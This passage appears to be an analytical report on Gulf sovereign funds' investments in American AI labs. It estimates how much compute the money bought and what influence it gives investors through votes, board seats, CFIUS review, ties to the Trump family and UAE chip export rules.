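MGX paid an estimated $7.4 billion for its Anthropic stake. If Anthropic spends 70% of that on compute, the resulting $5.2 billion could pay for 0.6 GW of computing capacity for a year at cost, or build 0.13 GW outright, which would hold about 33,000 Rubin chips. Anthropic has not yet spent most of the money on either.

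### How one dollar of shares pays for several dollars of building

Lenders will pay for most of a data centre if someone else takes the first losses. That is the owners' role: if the project earns less than expected, their equity shrinks before the lenders lose anything. When loans cover a fraction d of the cost, each dollar of equity supports this much building:

1 ÷ (1 − d)

Each dollar of equity funds $3.33 of total spending at 70% debt, the share that BlackRock's partnership with MGX and Microsoft planned, and $5 at 80%. At 70% debt, a $1 billion equity investment pays for about 83 MW. That is a little over half the capacity of one building at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, which Epoch AI puts at 147 MW.

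According to Nvidia, lenders also typically require a single tenant to guarantee payment for a data centre's whole capacity over a long period. AI labs struggle to give that guarantee because they are growing faster than their "balance sheets and credit profiles can support". Nvidia has begun to reassure lenders by promising a minimum income for part of some sites, and it takes a share of the rent above that minimum.

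Gulf equity can therefore help secure loans by going either into the building, where it absorbs losses, or into the lab, where it makes the tenant more creditworthy. The effect in the lab is harder to measure. Nvidia's complaint about weak balance sheets came in August 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic had raised a combined $217 billion in that year's funding rounds, so equity on that scale had evidently not solved the problem.

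The multiplied figure is only an upper limit on what the equity made possible, because lenders would probably have funded a different data centre if this one had lacked an owner.

### What would have happened without it

Nvidia's data-centre sales were $107.6 billion in the three months to October 2026, according to its results. The roughly $27 billion that Gulf funds put into American assets in the first half of the year would have covered about 23 days of those sales.

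The big cloud companies' budgets are even larger. Quartz (2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together raised their capital spending from $224 billion in 2024 to $413 billion in 2025. Nvidia expects the five largest cloud companies to spend nearly $800 billion in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027. If the Gulf funds reach their forecast of $136 billion for 2026 and half goes to the United States, that $68 billion will equal about 8.5% of the five companies' spending. The share would be smaller if it counted only the Gulf funds' AI investments.

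Labs have also had other sources of money. Nvidia has invested nearly $50 billion in them. It has also recruited six financial firms, including BlackRock and Brookfield, to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors for AI infrastructure. Some of that may come from the Gulf, since MGX and the Kuwait Investment Authority already invest alongside BlackRock and Brookfield. Anthropic raised over $107 billion in November through its listing and an accompanying private share sale. Labs also have revenue, which Huang described as growing very fast, but they spend much of it on serving customers.

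Anthropic's unspent cash is the best evidence that it could have managed without MGX in 2026. Without MGX's estimated $7.4 billion, it would still have had almost $124 billion on hand before its listing. This evidence is weaker than it looks because a company needs cash in reserve to persuade landlords and lenders to sign long contracts, but losing 6% of the reserve would hardly have stopped Anthropic from building.

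More money may also fail to produce more chips. In August Nvidia's customers forecast enough demand to double its revenue in the following financial year, which roughly matches calendar 2027. Nvidia expected to supply enough for 70% growth, and raised that to about 75% in November, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026). If the August demand forecast still holds, Nvidia can meet about seven-eighths of it. When supply is this short, extra spending mostly moves chips from one buyer to another or raises their price. Gulf money can then help the lab that receives it while adding little to the industry's total computing power.

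The case that Gulf money was decisive rests on timing. In 2025 none of the main independent labs had listed its shares, and Nvidia had not yet set up its financing programme. Amodei warned Anthropic's staff that year about the need for Gulf capital. A lab that raises money six months late may also lose more than six months of progress, because a rival can sign for the land and power first, and the next suitable site may not be available for two or three years.

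An early investor can also bring in others. MGX was one of four initial equity investors in Stargate, and banks are more willing to lend to a project that already has equity investors. The public record does not show that any lab was about to lose a site or cancel a training run when a Gulf fund invested. Proving that would require a dated contract that the lab could not have signed without the fund's money, or a rival offer on much worse terms.

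Epoch AI found in June that the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Companies that once paid for data centres out of income now need to borrow or draw down savings, and they compete with the labs for lenders. This competition makes other investors' money scarcer, so a Gulf fund's cash is more valuable than its share of total spending suggests.

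Replacing the Gulf money might also have changed who owned the AI companies. Amazon or Google could probably have covered a missing Gulf contribution to Anthropic, but they would have wanted shares in return. If America had turned the Gulf money away, the funds would have invested it elsewhere. Some might have gone to China, their second-largest destination in the first half of 2026 (Belbagi, 2026, *Where will Gulf sovereign wealth funds focus their security investments?*).

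On this evidence, other investors could have replaced at least half of the Gulf money in 2025, and most of it by late 2026. Both estimates are judgements, and the one for 2025 is much less certain.

### Turning compute into months

Extra compute lets a lab reach a given scale earlier than it otherwise would. Suppose the compute at the frontier grows g-fold each year, and investors give a lab a fraction f more than it would have had. The lab then has today what it would otherwise have had when growth had multiplied its compute by 1 + f. The time saved, in months, is:

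12 × ln(1 + f) ÷ ln(g)

For example, if a lab's compute grows fourfold each year, 10% more compute gains it about 0.8 months. If other investors would have replaced half the money, the lab gains about 0.4 months.

Published growth rates are below fourfold a year. Epoch's seven-month doubling time for the largest single site works out to about 3.3 times a year. ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?* describes an older Epoch study of 500 AI supercomputers, which found a doubling every nine months, or about 2.5 times a year. When growth is slower, the same extra compute saves a lab more time, because the lab would have waited longer to get it.

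There is no published value for f, but the investment figures give rough limits. The table compares Gulf money with everything else the labs raised, on the assumption that compute rises in proportion to money. The first row uses the estimate for MGX's stake in Anthropic. The second shows the result if every Gulf dollar invested in America in the first half of 2026 went into that year's four big funding rounds. The third uses the higher limit that applies if Global SWF left MGX out of its count. Each range runs from the result for a seven-month doubling time to the result for a nine-month one.

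| Gulf money | Months gained if nobody would have replaced it | If others would have replaced half | If others would have replaced 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $7.4 billion of Anthropic's $141 billion | 0.5–0.7 | 0.3 | under 0.1 |
| $27 billion of $237 billion | 1.2–1.6 | 0.6–0.8 | 0.1 |
| $46 billion of $237 billion | 2.2–2.8 | 1.0–1.3 | 0.2–0.3 |

The table omits borrowing because it largely cancels out. Other investors' equity supports loans too, so multiplying only the Gulf share by three would exaggerate its effect. Adding the rows together would count some money twice, because they are different estimates of overlapping sums.

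As an extreme case, suppose all $68 billion that Gulf funds might invest in America in 2026 became equity in AI data centres, with loans covering 70% of the cost. That would pay for $227 billion of construction. If all of it came on top of the cloud companies' $800 billion, it would add 28% and bring the industry forward by about two and a half to three months. The real effect must be much smaller, because the $68 billion includes many investments outside AI and there would not have been enough chips for that much construction.

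The formula works poorly when something other than money limits the labs. If there are no more chips or power to buy, f is close to zero for the industry, however much investors provide. A shortage also slows growth, which makes existing compute more valuable. If frontier compute took two years to double, a lab with 10% more than its rivals would be over three months ahead. In a shortage, the labs that spent their money before supply ran out benefit most from it.

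The formula also measures only the time to reach a given amount of compute, leaving out better training methods that can produce a more capable model from the same amount. If a lab is short of good ideas, getting chips a month earlier may advance its models by much less than a month. But extra compute also lets researchers run more experiments, which can help them find better methods, so the formula could overstate or understate the lead. The lab may also use the new capacity to serve customers, in which case its research benefits only through higher revenue.

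A smooth curve also can't show the effect of a one-off rescue. If Gulf money had saved a lab from bankruptcy, or secured the only large site available that year, the effect could have been far more than a month. The case that the money was decisive in 2025 would need to rest on a specific event of that kind, not just on a larger f in the formula.

### Whether the money will keep coming

By December 2026, the Iran war had entered its tenth month. *The Gulf's Guns-and-Butter Problem Could Ripple Across the Globe*, from the American think tank Council on Foreign Relations, reports that the war is draining the Gulf's budgets and widening the differences between its economies. Gulf capital is still paying for American AI infrastructure, it reports, but on tighter terms, while China offers cheaper alternatives.

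Higher oil prices offset some of the damage. Brent crude, the international benchmark, rose from about $73 a barrel when the war began to around $95 in late November. But a higher price only helps countries that can ship their oil, and the war has restricted traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, the exit from the Persian Gulf. Futures contracts for delivery in a year trade at about $76, so governments cannot count on the extra income lasting. Fighting resumed in late August after a lull of more than a month, and Ahmed (2026) reports in *Iran War Threatens the Economies of Trump's Gulf Allies* that it is hampering Saudi, Qatari and Emirati efforts to earn more outside oil.

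The deal figures look much stronger. After a record first half, 2026 is forecast to be the second-busiest year ever, according to Martin. But deals take months to negotiate, so some that closed in the spring were probably under negotiation before the war. *Gulf sovereign funds defy war uncertainty with record first-half investments* (Khan, 2026) also describes the first-half money as "committed", which may mean that the funds had not yet paid all of it. The deals the funds start in 2027 will be a better test of the war's effect.

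The strain appears heaviest on Saudi Arabia's PIF, the fund that matters less to American AI labs. Saudi Arabia wants $100 billion a year of foreign investment by 2030 to help pay for its economic plans, but *Saudi's economic transformation collides with war and falling FDI* (Hancock, 2026) reports that such investment has been falling. If foreigners hold back, the government has more reason to make PIF cover the gap. The fund already holds many domestic assets, and AGSI considers it a suitable source of money for defence and infrastructure. *Saudi Arabia's Vision 2030 faces a costly war test* (Hancock, 2026) reports that a strike hit the PIF tower in Riyadh in November. The largest known Saudi investment in an American lab is Humain's $3 billion in xAI, so the labs would lose little funding if Saudi Arabia pulled back.

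Abu Dhabi's money matters more to them and looks safer. The Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, which manages $1.1 trillion, has almost no domestic holdings, and AGSI argues that a shift towards investing at home would be a major change for it. L'imad is already planning to spend billions on ports outside the Strait of Hormuz. If Abu Dhabi's priorities change, the $49 billion committed to MGX's first fund can keep flowing for several years, although MGX would find it harder to raise a second fund.

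Gulf funds could also raise cash by selling their shares, which the listings of SpaceX and Anthropic have made easier. A large sale could lower a lab's share price, so the lab would raise less from the next shares it sold, but it would keep the compute it already had.

The war also affects data centre finance through interest rates. Several central banks raised rates in 2026 because of high inflation, which the war has contributed to. On a $40 billion site with 70% debt, one extra percentage point of interest costs $280 million a year, about 3% of Epoch's figure for the yearly cost of a gigawatt. Builders can absorb that, but they would have a much bigger problem if lenders demanded more equity. Cutting the loans from 70% of the cost to 50% would reduce the amount of construction each dollar of equity supports from $3.33 to $2.

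A Gulf withdrawal could hurt the labs more in 2027 than it would have in 2026. Nvidia expects the largest cloud companies to increase their spending by more than $500 billion in 2027, and those companies were already running short of spare cash. If stock markets also fell, the other investors who could have replaced Gulf money in late 2026 might no longer be willing to.

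## Checking what influence the investors get

The size of an investor's stake is a poor guide to its influence. Amazon and Google together own 28% of Anthropic but hold non-voting shares, while the company's seven co-founders control one special share that carries 50.1% of the votes and no claim on profits. Finding out what a Gulf fund can make a lab do requires checking several channels of influence separately, because the evidence for each is in a different place.

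| Channel | What it lets an investor do | Where to look |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Votes | Elect directors, approve or block mergers | Company charter, prospectus |
| Board or observer seat | Argue for a policy before the company adopts it | List of directors, investors' rights agreement |
| Information rights | See accounts, plans or research that outsiders cannot | Investors' rights agreement, side letters |
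| The next cheque | Attach conditions to future money | The lab's cash, and who else is offering |
| Commercial contracts | Slow or withhold chips, power or orders | Contracts attached to stock market filings |
| Political favour | Help or hurt a lab through a government | Ethics disclosures, official letters, journalism |

A side letter is a private agreement between a company and one investor. Companies rarely publish these letters, so outsiders can often tell only who invested in an unlisted lab.

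### Votes and board seats

Anthropic is the easiest of the three labs to check, because it had to publish its share structure before listing in November 2026. The public bought Class A shares, which have one vote each. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that the Class A shares together can never have more than 49.9% of the votes. The founders' single Class F share has the rest. Anthropic warned buyers that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a shareholder vote. Its business partners mostly hold Class N shares, which have no votes except where the law requires them.

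MGX's reported gain gives a rough idea of its voting power. If it paid $7.4 billion for its stake and had gained $20 billion by the first day's close, it owned about 280 million shares, slightly more than the 240 million or so that each co-founder owns. Anthropic has about 17 billion shares, and roughly a third appear to be Class N. If MGX's shares are all Class A, it has about 2.5% of that class:

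2.5% × 49.9% = 1.2% of all votes

Those votes could come to matter a little more. If most of the co-founders cannot agree on how to use the Class F share, its votes are split in the same proportions as the public's Class A votes, which would double MGX's weight. The Class F share also disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three co-founders in it for 90 days. Even then, MGX would need allies with many times its holding.

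Gulf investors would find it even harder to influence Anthropic's board. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects a majority of the directors, and the founders' share determines who fills the other seats. The trust predates the Gulf investments. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the original design, in which the trust would start by electing one of five directors and reach three as time passed or as the company hit fundraising milestones. Raising money could therefore speed up the transfer of board control to people whom investors do not choose. Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, but outside shareholders cannot. A Gulf fund that wanted a seat would have to persuade the trustees or the founders.

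Since a reorganisation in October 2025, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation has appointed OpenAI's directors and can remove them, so MGX cannot elect a director by buying more shares. MGX's agreements with OpenAI are not public and could include an observer seat or a veto over particular decisions.

xAI is now owned by SpaceX, so control of it depends on votes at SpaceX. Before the two companies merged, filings with the US communications regulator showed that Elon Musk held about 42% of SpaceX's shares and 79% of its votes. The merger and the June listing will have changed both figures, but Musk would have to lose over a third of his votes before everyone else could outvote him. Gulf investors are unusually well represented among the other shareholders. An article republished by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC lists PIF, QIA, MGX, the Oman Investment Authority and Abu Dhabi's International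 Holding Company among the backers of Musk's businesses before he combined them. The terms of their first investments are mostly private.

### Information

Anthropic attached 33 exhibits to its prospectus, including an investors' rights agreement (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Such agreements usually entitle large private investors to regular accounts, and that right usually ends when a company lists and has to publish its accounts. Anthropic blacked out large parts of the commercial contracts, including the prices it pays for chips and the revenue targets attached to Google's funding. US rules allow this for terms that a company considers confidential and not material to investors.

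MGX follows the finances of the labs it has invested in. According to Varghese, directors at its October board meeting noted strong revenue growth at both Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI published no accounts, but it does give investors figures, and some of those reach the press. So the board may have seen private accounts or only the figures reported in the press.

Accounts would help MGX decide what to pay for shares, but they would not help anyone build a model. Access to training methods, the results of unreleased models, or a model's weights (the billions of numbers that training produces) would matter much more in the race to AGI. There is no public sign that any Gulf fund has a right to these.

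A lab also has a commercial reason to limit what MGX sees, because MGX owns shares in its rivals. Those stakes also affect how fast MGX would like each lab to go. In Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, stated that the company had warned investors with access to its confidential information that they would lose that access if they made more than a passive investment in a competitor. If OpenAI applied that rule to MGX, the fund had to choose between that access and an active role at Anthropic or xAI.

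Twitter, which now belongs to SpaceX, is a precedent for Gulf investors getting more than the public terms suggest. When Musk bought the company in 2022, the Washington Post reported that investors who put in at least $250 million would receive confidential information about the business. QIA put in $375 million. Such a right can stay hidden in a side letter for years before a journalist or a court reveals it.

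### The next cheque, and the people who supply the chips

An investor with no votes can still have power over a company that expects to ask it for money again. That power depends on how badly the company needs the money and how many other investors would provide it.

Anthropic no longer needs money from any particular Gulf fund. The banks handling its listing used their full option to buy extra shares, and Anthropic (2026) reports its own proceeds as about $91.6 billion before fees. Adding the $26 billion private sale of non-voting shares and the cash it held before the listing gives a total of almost $250 billion, minus whatever it has spent since. MGX's estimated $7.4 billion is about 3% of that total.

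MGX's individual investments may have been smaller than its prominence suggests. Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026) reported on 10 February that MGX was discussing contributing hundreds of millions of dollars. That would have been at most about 3% of the round, which eventually raised $30 billion. MGX may have raised its offer before Anthropic named it a co-lead, but if it did not, it must have bought most of its stake in other rounds.

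OpenAI may have more reason to keep MGX content, because OpenAI has no stock market listing through which to raise money and MGX has returned with new money five times.

Anthropic's compute suppliers have stronger and better documented leverage. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. The chip designer Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes in place of cash rent for chips. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if they are issued during what the contract calls a breach period. Amazon's money also depends on milestones, although Amazon has capped its stake at 12%. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's total compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. A late delivery or an enforced penalty would affect Anthropic within weeks, whereas an unhappy MGX could do little except sell its shares.

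Gulf investors get this kind of leverage only when they also supply a lab with compute or buy large amounts of its services. G42 is building OpenAI's planned Abu Dhabi site, and xAI has agreed to develop a data centre with Humain, so Gulf investors could have this leverage over both labs.

### Amodei's memo

The best evidence of how a lab thinks about this influence is a message that Dario Amodei sent to Anthropic's staff in July 2025, made public in WIRED's *Leaked Memo Anthropic CEO Says the Company Will Pursue Gulf State Investments*. Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek money from the UAE and Qatar, although it had earlier declined Saudi money, according to The American Bazaar.

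The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* quotes Amodei's estimate that the Middle East had "easily $100B or more" of capital. He wrote that access to it would be a very large benefit to a company trying to stay at the frontier, and that staying there without it would be substantially harder. He expected Anthropic to get part of this capital, which he thought would still be many billions.

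Amodei distinguished taking Gulf money from building data centres in the Gulf. Anthropic had opposed placing large AI clusters in the region, arguing that this would give authoritarian governments power over the technology itself, and he did not withdraw that argument. He thought an investment could avoid the problem if it was narrow enough. Particle.news' *Anthropic to Seek Gulf State Investments Despite Ethical Concerns* describes the plan as purely financial deals that would limit investors' leverage over the technology.

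Amodei conceded that the investment would probably enrich "dictators", which he called a real downside. He justified accepting it by saying that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. He also told staff that an investor who might join future rounds gains some soft power, even without formal rights, which makes later requests harder to refuse. To limit this, he proposed seeing how much Anthropic could raise without concessions, and refusing if investors asked for more. He expected outsiders to accuse the company of hypocrisy.

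In part of the memo, Amodei described a race to the bottom among competing labs, in which each gains by moving closer to Gulf governments than the last. Anthropic had wanted the labs to avoid this together, but they had not, and Amodei wrote, "I really wish we weren't in this position, but we are."

The distinction between money and data centres holds up fairly well. Anthropic kept its votes and board out of investors' hands, and owning shares in San Francisco's AI companies gives an investor no chips to seize. The warning about soft power was reasonable in 2025, when Anthropic expected to keep raising money from a small group of very rich investors. It became much weaker after a listing in which buyers ordered nearly seven times the shares on offer. If the Gulf funds ever had this kind of power over Anthropic, it was probably greatest between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026.

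### The charge of inconsistency

In June 2026 the American news site The Intercept revived the accusation that Amodei had anticipated. Biddle (2026), in *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, compared the company's funding with a policy paper it had published in May. The paper argued that democracies must lead in developing AI, and warned about the Chinese government using it for censorship, repression and hacking. It did not mention that Abu Dhabi, which Biddle calls a repressive dictatorship, owned part of Anthropic. Biddle concluded that Anthropic was as "ethically flexible" as its competitors.

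The facts behind this are sound, but the investment was hardly hidden, since MGX was on the published list of investors for the May round. Anthropic could reply that the UAE is an American partner with no prospect of overtaking the United States in AI, so owning part of a lab does not make it a rival in the way China is. That would reconcile the investment with the company's argument about national power, but not with its argument about repression, because Amodei had earlier written that democracies should set the terms for AI partly to prevent human rights abuses inside authoritarian countries. His memo is the closest thing to a company answer, and in it he acknowledged the moral downside and accepted it.

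Anthropic could have violated its own standards by taking Abu Dhabi's money without giving MGX any say in its decisions. To show influence, a critic would need to find a decision that the investment changed. They could compare what Anthropic said about Gulf governments, surveillance or chip exports before and after the investments, and then check whether labs without Gulf investors changed their views over the same period. The paper may have left out the Gulf to avoid offending a shareholder, but a paper about competition with China would probably have left it out anyway.

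### How CFIUS decides

The US government has its own test of whether a foreign investor has influence. Sidley's *U.S. Treasury Publishes Its Proposal* (2026) explains that the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which the Treasury chairs, can block transactions or attach conditions to them to protect national security. The committee's powers depend on what the investor gets with the shares.

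The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) can review any deal that gives a foreigner control of an American business. Control means the power to decide important matters, such as selling the main assets or dismissing senior managers. A minority shareholder with certain vetoes can have that power.

Since a 2018 law, the committee can also review some stakes without control, if the business deals in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. Such a stake qualifies if it brings any one of these:

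- access to technical information that is not public
- a seat on the board, an observer's seat, or the right to nominate someone to either
- a part in decisions about the technology, infrastructure or data, beyond voting shares

A passive stake brings none of them, and the committee normally cannot review it. An investor with 10% of the votes or less does not have control if it holds the shares purely as an investment.

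If MGX bought 2% of a lab in ordinary shares with no other rights, CFIUS could not review the purchase. If the lab also gave MGX a board observer's seat, CFIUS could review the same 2% stake, provided that the lab's technology or data made it a sensitive business. A state-owned fund must notify CFIUS in advance if it is buying at least 25% of the votes in such a business, but no Gulf fund is near that level at any of the three labs.

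Once it has a case, the committee considers what the investor might do, what the business would expose and how much damage could follow. A full review takes 45 days and an investigation can add another 45, after which the president may have to decide. The committee approves many deals with conditions, such as barring the investor's staff from seeing technical work.

These rules encourage Gulf funds to be passive investors. A fund that wants to close quickly in an oversubscribed round has a strong reason to give up the rights that would trigger a review, and Anthropic wanted purely financial investors anyway. But the committee keeps its cases confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether MGX or QIA ever had to file, or what they promised if they did.

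The committee does sometimes enforce the rules. In 2023 Bloomberg reported that it had forced Prosperity7, a venture fund belonging to Saudi Aramco, to sell its shares in Rain AI, a small chip company that Altman had also backed. A frontier lab would expose far more than Rain did, although Prosperity7's exact rights in Rain are not public.

### A faster route for trusted investors

Gulf funds have complained about the committee for years. When Trump collected their investment pledges in 2025, fund managers asked him in return to make it easier for them to buy American companies, according to Martin's *Gulf funds may be getting their wish for fast-track US deals* (2026).

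President Trump's America First Investment Policy, of February 2025, called for a fast track for investors from "specified allied and partner sources" (quoted in Gibson Dunn, 2026). The Treasury announced in May 2025 that it would build a Known Investor Program, and on 6 February 2026 it asked for public comment on the design. Under the proposal, investors who met strict conditions would give the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States detailed information about themselves before they had a deal to file, so that it could spend less time on them afterwards.

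The programme would change the speed of a review but not the test applied. It has no special category for Gulf funds, and investors from the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait do not have the exemptions from some of the rules that investors from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom already have. Pillsbury, a law firm, notes that the order names sovereign wealth funds as possible beneficiaries, provided they avoid "partnering with United States foreign adversaries".

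That condition could be a problem for Abu Dhabi, because Mubadala's chief executive is also envoy to China and G42's ByteDance shares stayed in the emirate. The largest Gulf funds may not qualify if the Treasury treats owning Chinese shares as partnering with an adversary. Otherwise, the condition excludes very few investors.

*Foreign Investment Attraction and CFIUS*, a paper from the Washington research organisation CSIS, gives a reason for caution even with buyers from friendly countries. CFIUS once objected when a German drug company tried to buy another that had American operations, because the buyer belonged to a Chinese investment firm. A fund like MGX raises the same question of who owns or funds the buyer, because it manages money for outside investors it has not fully named.

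### The Binance payment and the Trump family

The remaining way for a Gulf investor to gain influence is through the White House. This could affect government decisions that every lab depends on, including where American chips may be exported, but it gives the investor no power inside a lab.

In March 2025 MGX agreed to invest $2 billion in Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. On 1 May a co-founder of World Liberty Financial, a crypto company that the Trump family part-owns, announced that MGX would pay with World Liberty's stablecoin, USD1. A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to exchange for a dollar. The issuer invests the dollars it receives, usually in government debt, and keeps the interest. At 4%, $2 billion would earn World Liberty about $80 million a year for as long as the tokens stayed in circulation. MGX could have paid in ordinary dollars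 or in a much larger stablecoin.

At the end of January 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported a bigger transaction, in which a company backed by Sheikh Tahnoon, who chairs MGX, had agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty for $500 million. Eric Trump signed the agreement four days before his father's inauguration in January 2025. According to the newspaper, $187 million of the first payment went to Trump family entities, and two G42 executives joined World Liberty's board. So an Emirati investor did get a large stake and board seats in a company with influence in Washington, but that company was the president's family business, not an AI lab.

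Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, objected to the Binance payment as soon as World Liberty announced it. She and Senator Jeff Merkley asked the federal ethics office to look into it, arguing that a foreign government's fund was enriching the president. After the Journal's report, she called the stake corruption and said the administration should reverse its decision to let the UAE buy advanced AI chips. She and Senator Andy Kim also asked the Treasury secretary whether CFIUS should review the stake, because World Liberty might hold Americans' financial data.

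Trump told reporters that he did not know about the investment and that his sons handled the business. The White House has said that his children manage his assets in a trust and that there is no conflict of interest. World Liberty's spokesman said that the deal had no connection with chips and that neither Trump nor Steve Witkoff, the presidential envoy whose family co-founded the company, took part in it. In these statements, none of them denied that the money changed hands. The trust does little to remove the conflict, because Trump can still profit from the business and can easily learn who its investors are.

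Critics infer that the payments helped the UAE get its chips. The timing fits, since the two governments announced a framework for large chip sales about two weeks after World Liberty named MGX as its customer. The same people were involved in both deals on the Emirati side, and an American export rule of July 2026 names MGX. But the New York Times, which investigated the two deals in September 2025, found no evidence that anyone had explicitly offered one in return for the other. The administration had other reasons to sell, including keeping the UAE away from Chinese suppliers, and the Biden administration had already allowed Microsoft to work closely with G42.

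The evidence therefore supports the claim of a serious conflict of interest but does not prove an exchange of favours. Proving one would require messages or testimony from the officials who negotiated the chip sales. The labs' access to chips and sites in the Gulf may rest partly on a private relationship, which could become a liability for them if Congress investigates it or another president takes office.

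## Judging the data centres built in the Gulf

The data centres planned for Abu Dhabi and Saudi Arabia are part of a bargain in which Gulf states help finance computing capacity in the United States and Washington lets them buy advanced American chips for use at home. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that decides which exports need a licence, announced in *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) that the UAE had reaffirmed its commitment to make "matching investments" in American AI infrastructure.

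The White House said in May 2025 that the UAE would finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as its own. For the 5 GW campus planned in Abu Dhabi, that means another 5 GW in the United States. At $40 billion per gigawatt, this would cost $200 billion. If loans covered 70%, the remaining $60 billion in equity would still exceed MGX's entire first fund, which is $49 billion including money from outside the Gulf. It is unclear whether buying an existing operator counts. If it does, the $40 billion purchase of Aligned would meet much of the requirement while adding little new capacity.

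In trading chips for Gulf money, the United States may be giving up the scarcer of the two. By late 2026 other investors could have replaced most of the Gulf's money, while Nvidia could supply only about seven-eighths of the chips its customers wanted. The trade looks better for the United States if American companies use most of the chips that go to the Gulf.

### From single licences to an approved list

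The Commerce Department began requiring licences for AI chips bound for the Gulf in 2023, first through letters to chip companies and then, in October, through a general rule. Officials feared that Chinese buyers would get the chips through third countries. The rule relied on the department's existing country groups, including D:4, which covers countries that raise concerns about missile technology and included the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait. From then on, exporters had to describe each buyer and the intended use of the chips, then wait for officials to approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions.

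In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have replaced this case-by-case system with quotas. About 18 close allies could buy freely. Most other countries, including the Gulf states, could each import the equivalent of roughly 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips through 2027. A trusted local company could apply for a separate allowance of up to about 320,000. Approved American cloud companies could exceed these limits, but could put at most 7% of their AI computing power in any one of these countries. A 1 GW site full of Nvidia's Rubin chips has the computing power of about 2.3 million H100s, about seven times the allowance for a local company. An approved American cloud company could have built one only if it had at least 14 GW in total.

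On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. It promised a replacement, but in July 2026 the official in charge told Congress that the administration no longer planned one, according to *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morgan Lewis. The 2023 licence requirement still applied to the Gulf.

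Two days after the BIS announcement, the American and Emirati presidents unveiled the Abu Dhabi campus. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes it as the largest such deployment outside the United States. The two governments also signed a framework that tied chip sales to investment in America. The first large licences took another six months. In November 2025, the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* announced that G42 and Humain could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. The approvals came with "rigorous security and reporting requirements" (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*), but the details of those requirements are not public.

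The UAE's position improved again on 10 July 2026, when BIS removed it from D:4 and from D:3, a similar group for chemical and biological weapons. BIS also added it to A:5, the group with the easiest access to controlled American goods. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), the official text in the Federal Register, justifies the change partly by the UAE's help in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. It also cites Emirati direct investment in America "valued at over $1 trillion". That figure is much closer to the UAE's ten-year pledge than to any published count of its deals.

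### Who can now import without a licence

The UAE is in A:5, but BIS still enforces the chip licence requirement there, unlike in the group's other countries, and exempts a list of named buyers. Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* contrasts this rule with press coverage that described advanced computing hardware as licence-free for the whole country.

| Buyer | Licence needed for advanced AI chips? | Terms |
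| --- | --- | --- |
| UAE government agencies, including the armed forces | No | No expiry date. State-owned companies, contractors and grantees do not qualify |
| G42 and its cloud company, Core42 | No | Ends on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No | No expiry date |
| MGX | Yes | BIS "intends to favorably review" applications |
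| Other companies in the UAE | Yes | Can ask to join the list |
| Humain and other Saudi buyers | Yes | BIS decides case by case |

The exemption applies only if the company receiving the chips and every end user are on the list. Older bans on particular uses and users still apply, so an approved company cannot knowingly pass chips to a Chinese military supplier. A company that asks to join the list should get a decision within 30 days from the commerce secretary, who consults the secretary of state and the national security adviser. The text does not mention the Defense or Energy departments, which normally help review export licences.

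G42 and Core42 have until April 2027 to "become U.S. companies". Otherwise they must apply to stay on the list. Morgan Lewis notes that the rule does not define the phrase. Moving G42's headquarters to Texas might satisfy it, but Sheikh Tahnoon would still control the company. The deadline gives Washington some leverage over G42, because BIS can let the exemption lapse if the promised investment does not arrive. Washington has no similar deadline for the Emirati armed forces.

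Anthropic is not on the list, but it rents computers from Amazon and Google, which are. Whether it could use their chips in Abu Dhabi depends on whether a cloud customer counts as an end user.

Saudi Arabia gained nothing from the July rule, which does not mention it. Humain was allowed 35,000 chips in November 2025 and needs a new licence for more. Morgan Lewis expects the UAE rule to be the template if Washington extends similar treatment to other partners. A Saudi version would probably also name approved companies and exclude all others.

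### How much of the world's AI capacity this is

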